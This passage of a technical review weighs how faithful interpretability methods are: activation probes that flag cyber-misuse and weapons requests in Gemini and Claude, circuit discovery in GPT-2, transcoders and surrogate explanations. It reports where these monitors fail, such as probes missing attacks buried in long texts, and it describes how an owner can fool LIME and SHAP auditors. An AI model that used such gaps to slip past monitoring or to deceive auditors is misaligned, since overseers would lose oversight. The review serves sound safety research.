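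In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe trained on short requests missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of those inside very long texts, because it averaged its scores over every token and the rest of the text outweighed the relevant passage. The probe they selected uses a small network and scores each text by its highest-scoring short stretch. It missed only 3% of attacks in very long texts. The linear probe also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary short requests and 11% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to protect Gemini.

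Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, moved further from linearity by using a probe with a memory that it updates with each token. They trained it on about a million labelled passages. With its thresholds fixed, it flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test but 0.56% in a separate collection of coding work.

| Detector | Inputs | Detected | False alarms |
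|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | One deception dataset | 96% | 1% |
| High-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues | Six datasets unlike the training data | 43% | 1% |
| Linear probe of Kramár and colleagues | Short requests | 86.3% | 1.05% |
| Same linear probe | Very long requests | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Selected probe of Kramár and colleagues | Short requests | 91.4% | 0.7% |
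| Same selected probe | Very long requests | 97.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe with memory of Alfano and colleagues | Long sessions with an AI agent | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless sessions |
| Same probe with memory | Isolated requests | 78.7% | 5.7% |

The tasks and the harmless inputs differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. They do show that we can infer little about the rates on another kind of input from one pair of rates.

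The network can also change while the inputs stay the same. Shire and Kim kept a probe and its threshold fixed and replaced the language model with an updated version. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 main comparisons. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same, but many harmless prompts cross the threshold. Choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% without new labels, but checking that the probe still detects harmful prompts requires labelled examples.

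### What the rates mean for a million requests

Suppose a probe detects 95% of bad requests and raises false alarms on 1% of good ones, and one request in 10,000 is truly bad. Out of a million requests:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Good (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The probe misses five bad requests (the unsafe-side disagreements) and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the requests it flags are bad. In total, it disagrees with the correct label on 10,004 requests, or 1.0%. A probe that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would disagree on only 100, or 0.01%. Because a useless probe can have the lower disagreement rate, a safety claim needs separate figures for missed bad requests and false alarms.

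If the probe's detection rate fell to the 43% that McKenzie and colleagues measured, it would miss 57 bad requests. If its false-alarm rate rose to the 15.12% that Shire and Kim saw after an update, it would raise about 151,000 false alarms.

Developers can cope with many false alarms by sending flagged requests to a better classifier that uses more compute. If this classifier also detects 95% of bad requests and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, about 100 false alarms remain. Missed bad requests rise from five to about ten, because the classifier misses about five of those the probe caught.

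In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement on real traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, running it in the background for a month. A linear probe on the model's activations passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of all traffic. These rates show that the system adds little compute and would rarely refuse users' requests, but measuring how much it misses requires labelled examples. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, a probe on an earlier Claude model let through harmful answers in about 1.4% of attempts, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chats.

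### Linear imitations of the output

A researcher can also fit a linear function to the network's final output, using the inputs x instead of the activations. This makes it a surrogate in the same sense as a tree, and *Faithful to What?* measures its fidelity with a *linearity score*:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where g is the linear function that best fits the network f, E is the average over inputs, and Var(f(x)) is how much the network's output varies. A score of 1 means that the network is exactly linear. A network that had learned the curve x·sin(x) scored −0.01.

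A linear surrogate captured 92% of the variation in a network's predictions of medical insurance costs (a score of 0.92), but it missed what made the network more accurate than a simple linear model. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in the real costs, a linear model trained directly on the data for 78%, and the surrogate for only 67%.

No linear surrogate could have kept that advantage, since no linear model can beat the best linear fit to the data. The further drop from 78% to 67% is odder, because if the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to the network would match the best linear fit to the data. The drop must therefore come from systematic errors in the network or from imperfect fitting, and it may not recur elsewhere.

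A second experiment, on Californian house prices, tests whether fidelity tracks accuracy when the inputs change. The network trained only on middle-income areas, where λ was about 0.65 and the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the richest tenth of areas, λ was also about 0.65, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.086 smaller than the network's.

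## Isolating a sparse circuit

A circuit is part of the network itself, with its weights unchanged, unlike a tree, program or probe, which a researcher fits to the network. To find a circuit, the researcher chooses a narrow task, ablates components (replaces their activity with something uninformative) and keeps those whose ablation hurts task performance.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) isolated a sparse circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". GPT-2 small's average was 3.56, which corresponds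 to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. It preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Ablating a head means replacing its output with another value. Later components may rely on the head's usual output, so replacing it with zero can break things that have nothing to do with the task. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output on sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the shop, Naomi gave a drink to". This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name should come next.

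They searched backwards from the output. For each head, they took its direct contribution to the answer from a three-name sentence and left the other heads alone. Only a few heads made much difference. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced those few, and continued until they had 26 heads, which carry out three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
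3. "Name-mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Two of the 26 heads lower the score of the correct name. Others are backups, which do very little until researchers ablate the name movers and then take over their function. A component can therefore contribute heavily to the output even if ablating it makes it look dispensable.

The circuit is also larger than it sounds. It contains 1.1% of the combinations of head and word position, but Wang and colleagues kept all the feedforward layers, and GPT-2 can't do the task without the ones after the first.

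Searching by hand is slow, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and layers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a shortcut that estimates the effect of ablating an edge as

(z′ − z) · ∇L,

where z is the activity on the edge for the ordinary sentence, z′ is its activity for an altered sentence, and ∇L is the slope of the loss, which is higher when the network does worse. If the activity would change by 2 and the loss rises by 0.3 per unit, the edge scores 0.6. One calculation of the slopes gives a score for every edge. But the loss can be flat at the starting point and steep further along, so Hanna and colleagues average the slope at five points on the way from one sentence to the other. They then build a circuit from high-scoring edges, aiming to keep 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the performance.

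Until then, researchers had often judged such methods by how many components their circuits shared with a circuit found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this overlap isn't enough to judge a method. The circuits from the original shortcut and from their improved version both overlapped heavily with the known ones, but the improved version's circuits did the tasks better.

### Scoring a circuit

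The usual score for a circuit is its normalized faithfulness,

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(M) is the full network's average score on the task, m(C) is the average score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the average score with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues reported 87% using the simpler ratio m(C)/m(M). The two formulas nearly agree here, because a network that receives only three-name activity has no reason to prefer Mary or John, so m(∅) is close to zero. The circuit's logit difference was therefore about 3.1.

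Despite its name, F compares only outputs, so it is closer to fidelity than to faithfulness. It is also weaker than the disagreement rate in one respect, because it compares averages. A circuit that scores too high on half the sentences and too low on the other half can have an F of 1 without matching the network on any of them.

F can also exceed 1. Suppose the name movers and their helpers add 5 to the logit difference, and the two heads that work against the right name subtract 1.44, leaving the network's 3.56. A circuit without those two heads has a logit difference of 5 and an F of 1.40. This circuit describes the network less accurately because it does the task better than the network does.

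Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit again with small changes to the procedure:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole heads | Much higher (median well over 100%) |
| Take replacement values from one three-name sentence instead of an average | Lower |
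| Ablate at every word position, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The first change is the most worrying because the circuit overshoots when tested as a set of edges. Wang and colleagues described it that way, so this is the fairest test of their claim.

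The last change matters because some percentages have tiny denominators. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.6. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.8/2.05, or 88%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 600%, which average to 338%. On a few real sentences, Miller and colleagues found values in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

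The choice of baseline can have just as large an effect. Some researchers replace activity with values from a sentence in which Mary and John have swapped places, so that the right answer becomes "John". Replacing all activity this way should give a logit difference of about −3.56 instead of zero. A circuit that left the network undecided between the names would then have an F of (0 + 3.56)/(3.56 + 3.56), or 50%. An F of 85% on this scale means the circuit keeps only 70% of the network's logit difference.

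Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single right way to ablate, because the method partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer built to output the share of letters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every text of a given length. The edge belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting its activity to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if it means substituting values from another text, which changes nothing. Similarly, a researcher should replace activity with zeros to learn why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, but with averages to learn how it picks the right name. Anyone who reports a value of F therefore has to report the ablation method too.

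*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied stricter tests. If a circuit is equivalent to its network, each should outscore the other about equally often. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the rest of the network should retain no information about it. If the circuit is minimal, removing any edge should have a noticeable effect. The names circuit failed all three tests, and removing about 20% of its edges made little difference. The circuit still isn't arbitrary, since it matched GPT-2 better than random circuits did, even random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole network.

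### How the size depends on the score required

A circuit has no fixed size, because requiring a higher F adds edges. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured this trade-off in two versions of GPT-2 small. Both were trained further on the same text. For one of them, the training also repeatedly shifted the numbers that represent each word in the direction that most increased the loss, which makes a model more robust to small disturbances. Both versions were more than 99% accurate on the names task.

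| F required | Edges, standard model | Share of all edges | Edges, robust model | Share of all edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1.6% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 85% | 1,000 | 3.1% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 90% | 4,000 | 12% | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 95% | 16,000 | 49% | 2,000 | 6.2% |

Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, each roughly double the last, so the smallest sufficient circuit could have about half as many edges as the table lists, but that doesn't affect the main finding. At 70% the standard model looks simpler, at 85% the two look the same, and at 95% the robust model needs an eighth as many edges as the standard model. The advantage at 90% and 95% held for all four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and for a pair of models trained on different text.

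Another common measure of simplicity would have favoured the robust model throughout. Elimadi broke down the activity of one layer into sparse features and found that the names task involved 1,196 features in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one. But the robust model's circuit was no smaller at low values of F. Elimadi counts something as a circuit only if its F is at least 85%, which is reasonable, but the result can still be a tie or an eightfold difference depending on which F above that is chosen. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task, which the two versions perform equally well.

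For the standard model, going from 85% to 95% takes 16 times as many edges and brings in up to half the network. These figures use swapped names, so even 95% means keeping only about 90% of the logit difference. A circuit small enough to read may not be accurate enough to support a safety claim, and one that is accurate enough may be nearly as hard to read as the network. Researchers have sometimes settled for much less. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a well-known study that built circuits from features interpreted only circuits with an F of 0.21.

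### One task, several circuits

A circuit also depends on the sentences the researcher used to find it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variation.

The circuit can change when the researcher draws a new batch of sentences of the same form. Wu and colleagues reduce this variation by improving the shortcut for scoring edges. Hanna and colleagues' version gives equal weight to the slope at each point between the two sentences. The new version weights each slope by how much the edge's activity changes over that stretch. The resulting circuits overlapped at least as much from batch to batch, and often more.

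A deeper problem is that rewording a sentence may change which circuit the model uses. Wu and colleagues tested how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the book on the table is" and "the books on the table are". They isolated a circuit for each sentence and compared circuits across sentence patterns. The patterns fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so GPT-2 small seems to have at least two ways of doing what looks to people like one task. In another test, they tried to use a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on a second sentence, but the model shifted towards singular ones.

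Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list every way of phrasing the task. This is a problem for claims such as "this circuit is how the network refuses dangerous requests", since people trying to get around a refusal will look for new phrasings. The evaluation distribution for a circuit therefore has to specify the sentence patterns as well as the task.

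Finally, F varies from sentence to sentence. In one extreme case, F was within 0.27 of its ideal value of 1 for a 31-edge circuit, but off by about 80 for a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues traced such values to near-zero denominators, as in the example with 0.1 and 0.6, and argue that they are mostly harmless because the gap between circuit and network is small. The gap is small, but it can still change the answer. If the network's logit difference is 0.1 and the circuit's is −0.3, they differ by only 0.4 but choose different names.

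### Networks with very few connections

A network's computations may be hard to isolate because nothing in training forces them to be separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

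They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. The search prunes with adjustable gates, much as Huang and colleagues did to shorten their programs, but each gate here controls one node, meaning a single neuron or channel, which is much smaller than an attention head. Closing a gate holds the node at its average activity. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code about equally well.

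One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the text.
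3. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

This circuit is about as easy to read as a circuit could be. Its neurons and channels have 41 connections to the network in total, so a reader could check the 32 outside the circuit for anything it leaves out.

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The researchers, working partly by hand, reduced the circuit for this task to seven nodes and four edges. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head averages this channel's output over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

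The circuit averages the detector's output over the text, so the result depends on the text's length as well as the number of open brackets. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else. In a text of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates them. In a text of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, which is below the cut-off, so the circuit treats the nested list as a simple one. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists. The full network did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. They also correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would make the network close a simple list twice.

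The researchers found the circuit using ordinary examples, but it correctly predicted mistakes on a different kind of input. This is much better evidence than a high F, and auditors need explanations that can make such predictions. But it is only one success, and Gao and colleagues closely examined just three circuits, which they picked because they looked simple.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In a first test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change into the dense model's activity. The dense model's probability of using the other mark rose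 steeply, though the effect was weaker in a second task.

### Circuits that the search creates

Gao and colleagues select circuits that get the right answer with few nodes, but the network may get its answers in a different way. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then looked for cases where the selected circuit did something the network didn't.

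One test used a nonsense task, in which the "right" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for a task the network never learned, although it needs more nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name, where a circuit can find the right pronoun from Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second method. Drori ran the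 search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. These circuits behaved very differently from one another on the same-gender sentences, and many gave the right pronoun almost zero probability.

Drori also found nodes whose role changed. One was positive for male names in the full network but negative for female names in the circuit. Someone who labelled the nodes from the circuit alone would misdescribe the network.

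These results don't transfer directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Drori set ablated nodes to zero because this made the circuits smaller, and thinks in hindsight that using averages might have made them more faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages, checked their descriptions by intervening on individual nodes, and agree that their ablation test is imperfect. Still, Drori's choice shows how the problem arises, because a researcher who keeps whichever methods give the smallest circuit at a given loss will tend to keep ones that make false circuits easier to find.

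A comment on Drori's article explains how a search can succeed without finding the real mechanism. When a network has thousands of nodes, the search can pick a set to delete whose effects on the output cancel out. The comment recommends deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If those nodes don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever of them are deleted.

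### Replacing the feedforward layers

Retraining a network to be sparse isn't an option for someone who has to explain an existing one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead build a replacement model, which is a copy of the network with more readable feedforward layers. A neuron in an ordinary feedforward layer often responds to several unrelated things. In place of these layers, the replacement model uses a cross-layer transcoder. Like the substitute layer that Paulo and Belrose trained, it has many features, only a few of them active at once. It approximates the output of layer ℓ as

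ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k, ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ,

where a(k) lists how active the features at layer k are, and W(k, ℓ) determines what they contribute to layer ℓ. Features at one layer can therefore contribute to the output of every later layer. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real output, plus a penalty for active features.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement on a small language model with 18 layers, 17 of which have feedforward parts. With 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text should be higher. The mismatches arise partly because errors build up, as each layer receives input that earlier replacements have already distorted. If each of 17 layers had an independent 4%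 chance of causing a mismatch, the replacement would match the original on only about half of prompts.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a far higher match of 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The transcoders, models and prompts differ, so the two figures don't show how much the technique has improved. The paper uses its figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason it found no circuit of a certain type in that model. A high match isn't enough to rule them out, because a replacement can produce the same next token through a different computation. For networks that process images, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only the late layers but dropped when they replaced every layer.

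To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a version that matches the original exactly. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the divisors in its normalisation steps, and hold these fixed. They also add an error term to each layer for each token, equal to the real output minus the transcoder's output. In the resulting graph, every feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms.

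In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right places, and from those features to the answer. Full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the explained share of the behaviour by 20%.

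### What the exact match is worth

The match is exact by construction, because the error term is defined as the layer's real output minus the transcoder's output. If the real output is 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the error term is 3. If the transcoder were useless and gave 0, the error term would be 10 and the match would still be exact, so an exact match on one prompt is no evidence that the transcoder is good. The match also doesn't carry over to other prompts. If the real output on a second prompt is 4 and the transcoder gives 6, adding the old error term of 3 gives 9, which is further from 4 than the transcoder's output alone.

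The correction stops errors from building up, so each feature has the activity it would have if it received the network's real activations. It also collects everything the features fail to explain into error terms. Researchers can then calculate how much of the influence on the answer passes through features and how much through error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues report scores of this kind. But the error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the explanation stops wherever a path leads back to one.

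Suppose the loan network had a transcoder that had learned only the income rule. For an applicant from row 8, with a home, a past default and no steady income, the features would all favour declining the loan, but the error term would be large enough to reverse the decision. The corrected model would approve the applicant, as the network does, but its features would explain none of the fault. An auditor who wants to rule out unsafe behaviour therefore needs to know how large the error terms are on the prompts where that behaviour might occur.

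Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another, only what information it moved. In the acronym example, "National" hardly influences the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its main effect is on the attention patterns. If a model ignored part of an instruction, the reason might lie entirely in those patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

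A better test is whether the replacement and the original react alike to a change. Ameisen and colleagues shifted the original's activity along a feature's direction and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The effects mostly matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely replacements for single layers match the original layer's response to small changes in its input. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, six transcoders did worse than a simple alternative that keeps the layer's own neurons but uses only a few at a time. Most of the transcoders' success came from features that were nearly copies of single neurons. The other features accounted for little of how the layers react, though people may find them easier to interpret.

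### Transcoders that skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every layer's output and still misrepresent the order of the network's computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a tiny hand-built network. The network takes four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines the results.

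The transcoder matched both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that supplied the second layer's output directly from the inputs. The answer therefore doesn't depend on the comparisons in the transcoder, although it depends on them entirely in the real network.

The training penalty encourages this. An active feature can contribute to more layers while adding little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the combined length of all its contributions. If a feature contributes with strength 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2. Four separate features that each contribute with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. A transcoder can therefore lower its penalty by doing as much as possible in the early layers, whether or not the network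 does the same.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders that each covered a single layer had about the same number in every layer. In a larger model, the two kinds produced different accounts of how the model completes the text of a common software licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, while the single-layer graph showed general grammatical rules as well as some memorisation. Nobody knows which is right. The researchers acknowledge that the single-layer transcoders might have introduced steps that the model does not perform, and that a lookup table is much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary language.

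One reader of an early online version pointed out that a single layer could compute the tiny network's function, and asked whether missing the second step mattered. The researchers replied that a transcoder is supposed to show people how the network solved the task, and this network used two steps. They had also suggested adding up the lengths for each layer separately, which would remove the discount. A reader who had tried this on another language model saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers.

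Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the replacement and the network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than yes and no. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads people to make wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers answered that even perfect predictions wouldn't make a circuit faithful, for the same reason that the two loan procedures differ despite giving the same answers.

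Each position makes sense for a different use. If a safety claim concerns only what the tiny network outputs on its 16 inputs, the transcoder supports it as well as a faithful explanation would. An engineer who wants to edit the network needs to know about the second step, because she would go to the wrong layer if she followed a graph that runs straight from the inputs to the answer.

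## Measuring where the disagreement falls

The reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network give different outputs, and an average can't identify them. To find them, the builder of a surrogate has to choose which inputs count, look at the worst cases, and compare groups of inputs. Planting faults in a model then shows whether an audit would catch them.

### Choosing which inputs count

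Burger separates the evaluation distribution from the *fitting distribution*, which supplies the inputs used to build the surrogate. People easily confuse the two when they use a local method such as LIME. LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of one input, and it is convenient to score that model on more such copies.

In one experiment, Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, scattered 3,000 random points around each, and fitted a simple surrogate to the network's probabilities there. He then scored each surrogate on 4,500 new points scattered in the same way.

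| Distance from the point being explained | Share of test points | Mean squared difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 |

The bottom row is the average of the other three, weighted by their shares:

0.043 × 0.109 + 0.174 × 0.084 + 0.783 × 0.044 = 0.054.

The surrogates were worst close to the point they were supposed to explain, but the overall score hardly shows it because few test points were there. Adding features makes nearby points much rarer. With ten features and the same scatter, only about 1.5 points in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the centre.

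Burger also compares each surrogate with a constant guess of the network's average probability. His *Target-Model Skill* is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared difference from the network to the constant's, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than the constant. It averaged 0.74 over all distances but only 0.26 within 0.3 of the point. Burger chose points on the network's decision boundary, where the network is hardest for a simple surrogate to match, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

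Altered copies can also be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of people in census data. About 73% of the copies broke a physical constraint, usually because they had a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have neither, so noise makes each figure negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Drawing copies from the 150 most similar real people produced no impossible ones.

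In a second test with six features, LIME's own sampling rarely broke these constraints, but an anomaly detector flagged 36% of its copies as unusual, compared with 10% of real people. Burger fitted LIME's linear model once to these copies and once to resampled real records, then scored both versions on real people similar to the one being explained. The mean squared difference from the original model was 0.017 with LIME's copies and 0.006 with real records. The most important feature also differed between the two versions in 90% of cases. LIME's copies were both more unusual and more spread out than the real records, so the test doesn't show which of these caused the larger error.

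### When the owner has something to hide

A model's owner can exploit unnatural copies on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how with a classifier that has two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is a biased classifier and ψ is a harmless one. The owner trains a third classifier on real and altered inputs to tell them apart. Real people then get the biased classifier's decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly get the harmless classifier's outputs because they mostly query altered inputs.

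In the test on COMPAS data, f used only race, and ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME's explanations ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, although the two-part classifier made the same decisions as f on all of them. In one example, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero. The attack was less effective against SHAP. It moved race out of first place for 84% of defendants, and the classifier built for SHAP matched f on only 91% of defendants.

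The false explanation looks accurate only on the inputs that LIME generates, so a check on real defendants would have caught the deception. Race and the made-up feature are unrelated, and about half of the defendants were African-American, so a rule based on the made-up feature would match the classifier's decisions about half the time.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends restricting queries to inputs that resemble real data. This removes the difference that the attack depends on, but it also limits what an auditor can learn. If two features always occur together in real data, the auditor can't find out which one the model uses without trying unnatural combinations.

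The person who runs the explanation method can cheat too. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an attack that shows auditors and the people affected by a decision different neighbourhoods of altered inputs. It also cites a proof that, for any explanation method meeting certain natural conditions, it is possible to construct data and classifiers for which the method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. Audits can still be useful, but an auditor who suspects the model's owner should choose the inputs and run the method independently.

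### Looking at the tail

Even on the right inputs, an average can hide a few very large disagreements. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for them in three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 small. The names circuit completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to", and the other completes phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third circuit is in a small transformer trained partly on code, and predicts which parameter a Python function's documentation should describe next.

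They measured the difference between network and circuit with the KL divergence,

Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)), summed over every possible next token t,

where p(t) is the probability the network gives to t and q(t) is the circuit's. It is zero when the two match exactly. If the network is certain of one token, the divergence is −ln q for that token, so a value of 5 means that the circuit gives it a probability of 0.7%.

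To run a circuit, they replaced all activity outside it with activity from another sentence. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, which gave a million pairs per circuit. In a milder version, the replacement sentence had to resemble the original. In the names task, this meant that the place and object stayed the same and only the names changed.

| Circuit | Replacement input | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Largest found |
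|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Any | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Names | Similar | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Documentation | Any | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Documentation | Similar | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Later year | Similar | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Only one pair in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile. With similar replacements, the names circuit has a fairly low mean, but its worst case is 15 times that mean.

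Using any replacement sentence changes the place and object as well as the names. In defence of this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the published account of the names circuit never mentions places or objects, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a good reason to run the harsher test, even though it may seem unfair, and the high mean suggests that the account leaves something out.

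Six of the ten worst pairs for the names circuit involve someone giving a kiss or a necklace. After "Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the network's first choice is "Erica" and the circuit's is usually "them". When the researchers grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly in the tail for kisses and necklaces. They suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. That can't explain every failure, because the other four pairs, including the very worst, involve a basketball. In the milder test, the circuit instead named the giver as the recipient in all ten of the worst cases.

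For the documentation circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same replacement input, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the original function had no such parameter.

A large divergence can also be harmless. The later-year circuit did worst on years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers, but in the ten worst cases its top answer still matched the network's. An auditor therefore has to examine the worst inputs as well as count them.

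The choice of measure affects which inputs look worst. Normalized faithfulness divides by the network's effect, so its worst scores often come from sentences where that effect is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found that the unnormalized gap between circuit and network tends to be larger where the network's effect is large.

### How many inputs a percentile needs

An auditor can set an upper limit for the 95th percentile of disagreement by drawing n inputs independently, sorting their disagreements from smallest to largest, and taking the k-th value. The limit is too low only if at least k of the draws fall below the true 95th percentile. Each draw has a 0.95 probability of falling below it, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that the limit is too low, whatever the distribution of disagreements.

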